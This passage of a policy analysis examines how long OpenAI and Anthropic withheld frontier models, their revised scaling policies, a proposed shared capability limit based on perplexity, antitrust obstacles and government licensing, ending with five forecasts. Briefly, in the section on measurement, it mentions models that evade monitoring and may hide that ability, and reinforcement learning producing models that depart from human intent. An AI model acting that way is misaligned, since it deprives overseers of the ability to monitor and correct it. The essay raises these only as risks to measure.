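| Model held back | Limit began | What ended it | Longest wait for a comparable public model |
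|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June | Nine weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI launched it in September | Under eight weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November | About seven weeks |

These are upper limits, because a rival may have offered something as good sooner. Even the upper limits are much shorter than the six months or more that the public waited for a full-size GPT-2.

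The narrower limits are still in place. Eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic and OpenAI both appear to reserve their least restricted cybersecurity models for approved customers. OpenAI has continued to develop specialised models for this work, and its *Safety* page dates the announcement of GPT-6 Cyber to 5 November.

### If a rival releases without safeguards

OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its rules in response to a rival. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled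 out the clause when it appeared.

The clause still seems to be in force. In August 2026 OpenAI announced plans to revise the policy (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it does not appear to have published a replacement.

Anthropic has changed its position much more. Its original 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. By October 2024 the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. On 24 February 2026 the company removed the general commitment to pause. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

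The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Its promises to delay now depend on what competitors do. They also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have dramatically sped up AI progress.

| What competitors are doing | What Anthropic promises |
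|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All that have or will soon have one can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| One adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

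Anthropic does not promise to delay if a competitor releases a highly capable model without safeguards, although it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations that the table does not cover. OpenAI's policy therefore promises to hold back but allows exceptions, while Anthropic's makes no general promise and lists the conditions under which it would make one.

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, so it dropped its promise to pause before anyone had tested it. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

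The new wording is probably a more accurate forecast of what Anthropic would do. In the earlier example, a firm with D between V and V + L holds back only while its rivals do. Anthropic has more or less written that it expects to be such a firm. None of the companies in the product cases put such a condition in writing. But a promise is more useful to the public than an accurate forecast, because outsiders can hold the company to a promise when it would rather go ahead.

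### A shared limit, and how to measure it

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits were meant to preserve human freedom and control, and could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

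OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. It said its September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". But as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that ignored it. Without those details, it is closer to the original Responsible Care than to the nuclear industry's inspections.

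OpenAI did suggest a measure, perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and a lower score is better. Engineers record the probability that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. They average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities to get the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words.

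Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, acknowledging that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss figures in return and gave three reasons why loss would not be enough. The main reason is that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, relays his comparison of four older OpenAI models on Anthropic's composite score for general capability.

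| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also warned that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Companies limited only in the first stage of training would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

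These are strong objections to using loss alone, and Pachocki had himself suggested combining it with other measures. Kaplan wants companies to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but they are easier to dispute. Companies would have to agree on which tests count, and a model that is good at evading monitoring might hide that ability. A rival might find "overall capability" as hard to define as IBM's "general purpose".

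### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could well count. People who prove that such an agreement cost them money can recover three times their losses.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

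The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. A company can lawfully hold back a model on its own, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself establish a conspiracy. But if there was an agreement, good intentions may not make it lawful. In 1978 the court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to stop competing on price to keep buildings safe. AI companies are therefore probably safest legally if each publicly adopts its own limits. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, the companies would individually adopt common limits.

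That route leaves each company less sure of what the others will do. In the earlier example with D = 18, a firm had to be about 47% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If joining an agreement adds an expected legal cost of 3, the firm has to be 67% sure before joining makes sense. An agreement would therefore have to make rivals much more trustworthy to be worth the legal risk.

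An antitrust waiver would remove the cost, but it could also protect companies that used safety as an excuse to avoid competing. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

### Government permission in practice

The US government can hold back every American company at once without the companies having to make an agreement. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited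 the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. If so, companies can no longer count on being able to release a model just because no statute forbids it. Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal does not count as restraint, because the company had no choice. OpenAI's limit on GPT-5.6 is harder to classify, because a company may think it unwise to refuse a request from a government that can order a withdrawal.

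This system raises D more directly than a lawsuit does, but companies can't easily predict by how much. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. An order that applies to only one company also drives its customers to competitors while it lasts. The US government can't withdraw a model that a Chinese company has already released for public download.

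Amodei and OpenAI both want something more formal. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's principles for legislation include outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

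### How far the product cases carry over

In some ways restraint should work better for frontier models than it did for voice cloning. Two students could copy GPT-2 for about $50,000 of computing, but a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train. Only a few companies can afford that, and they have reputations to protect, so a start-up with little to lose can't easily release what the others hold back. Body cameras and smart glasses also had few sellers, and restraint kept face recognition out of those markets for years. OpenAI did not undercut Anthropic when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, just as Motorola did not undercut Axon.

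Frontier companies also face unusually strong pressure from their own employees. In July 2026, according to Constantin, 1,134 employees of AI companies joined the calls that preceded OpenAI's proposal.

But the money at stake is far greater. If a new flagship model added only 10% to OpenAI's 2025 annualised revenue of about $20 billion, holding it back for seven weeks would cost about $270 million, more than adult mode might have earned in a year on the earlier estimate. L is probably also larger than it was for erotic chat, because a business that finds a better coding model may move most of its spending to it.

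Victims will also find it harder to hold anyone responsible. Scarlett Johansson knew which company to complain to, but a hospital locked out of its records usually can't tell which model the criminals used, if any. Hugging Face is an exception, because OpenAI investigated and disclosed what its models had done. Lawsuits may therefore restrain hacking tools less than they restrained imitations of film stars.

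A safeguard against hacking is also harder to design than a consent check. A voice-cloning company can check consent by asking the speaker to read a sentence aloud. But a security researcher and a criminal may type the same request into an AI model, so the model's developer has to judge who is asking. This makes gated access a natural choice, and it lets the developer keep selling the public version.

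Open-weight models limit how long companies can keep a capability out of general use. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The gap may be longer for hacking, and running a very large model still takes expensive hardware. But once a free model is good enough, its users can remove the safeguards, and Anthropic or OpenAI can't stop them by restricting their own models to approved customers.

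The frontier cases so far partly reverse the pattern in the product cases. Amazon and Microsoft kept their promises not to sell face recognition to police, but police bought it from other companies. When Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a frontier model, the public probably could not get an equally capable one anywhere for at least part of that time, and each company then released a comparable model itself. Competition from free models matters more for the limits that remain.

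### Five predictions

The revenue a company gave up by holding back a feature was the best predictor of whether it kept its promise, and it suggests that delays to frontier models will be short. There is an 85% chance that, through 31 December 2027, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will keep a publicly announced model off general sale for more than six months without selling the public another model that scores at least as well on Epoch AI's capability index. A serious accident during training is the most likely reason this forecast would be wrong.

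Workable safeguards let companies sell most of a product while holding back the riskiest part, as OpenAI did with voice cloning. There is an 85% chance that on 31 December 2027 both companies will still reserve at least one cybersecurity model, or a less restricted setting of one, for customers they have approved. The prediction is wrong if either company opens all such access to the public or ends it.

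Most of the market outcomes depended on whether substitutes were available. There is a 75% chance that an open-weight model will match or beat GPT-6 Astra on at least one published test of hacking ability given to both by 30 September 2027, a year after Astra's launch month. Governments could prevent this by persuading or forcing the leading open-weight developers, most of them Chinese, to keep their best models closed.

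When companies will hold back only if their rivals do, they need trust and a clear limit, and antitrust law makes both harder to arrange. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will not all have publicly adopted the same numerical limit on model capability by 31 December 2027 (80% confidence). OpenAI and Anthropic have already exchanged loss figures, so a new law or an antitrust waiver could quickly lead to a shared limit.

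Legal power got features withdrawn quickly in the product cases, and the Commerce Department acted within three days of Fable 5's release. There is a 60% chance that, by 31 December 2027, it will be publicly known that the US government has used a legal power at least once more to make an American company delay, restrict or withdraw a frontier model. This is the least certain of the five forecasts, partly because companies that expect an order may agree to a quiet request first.
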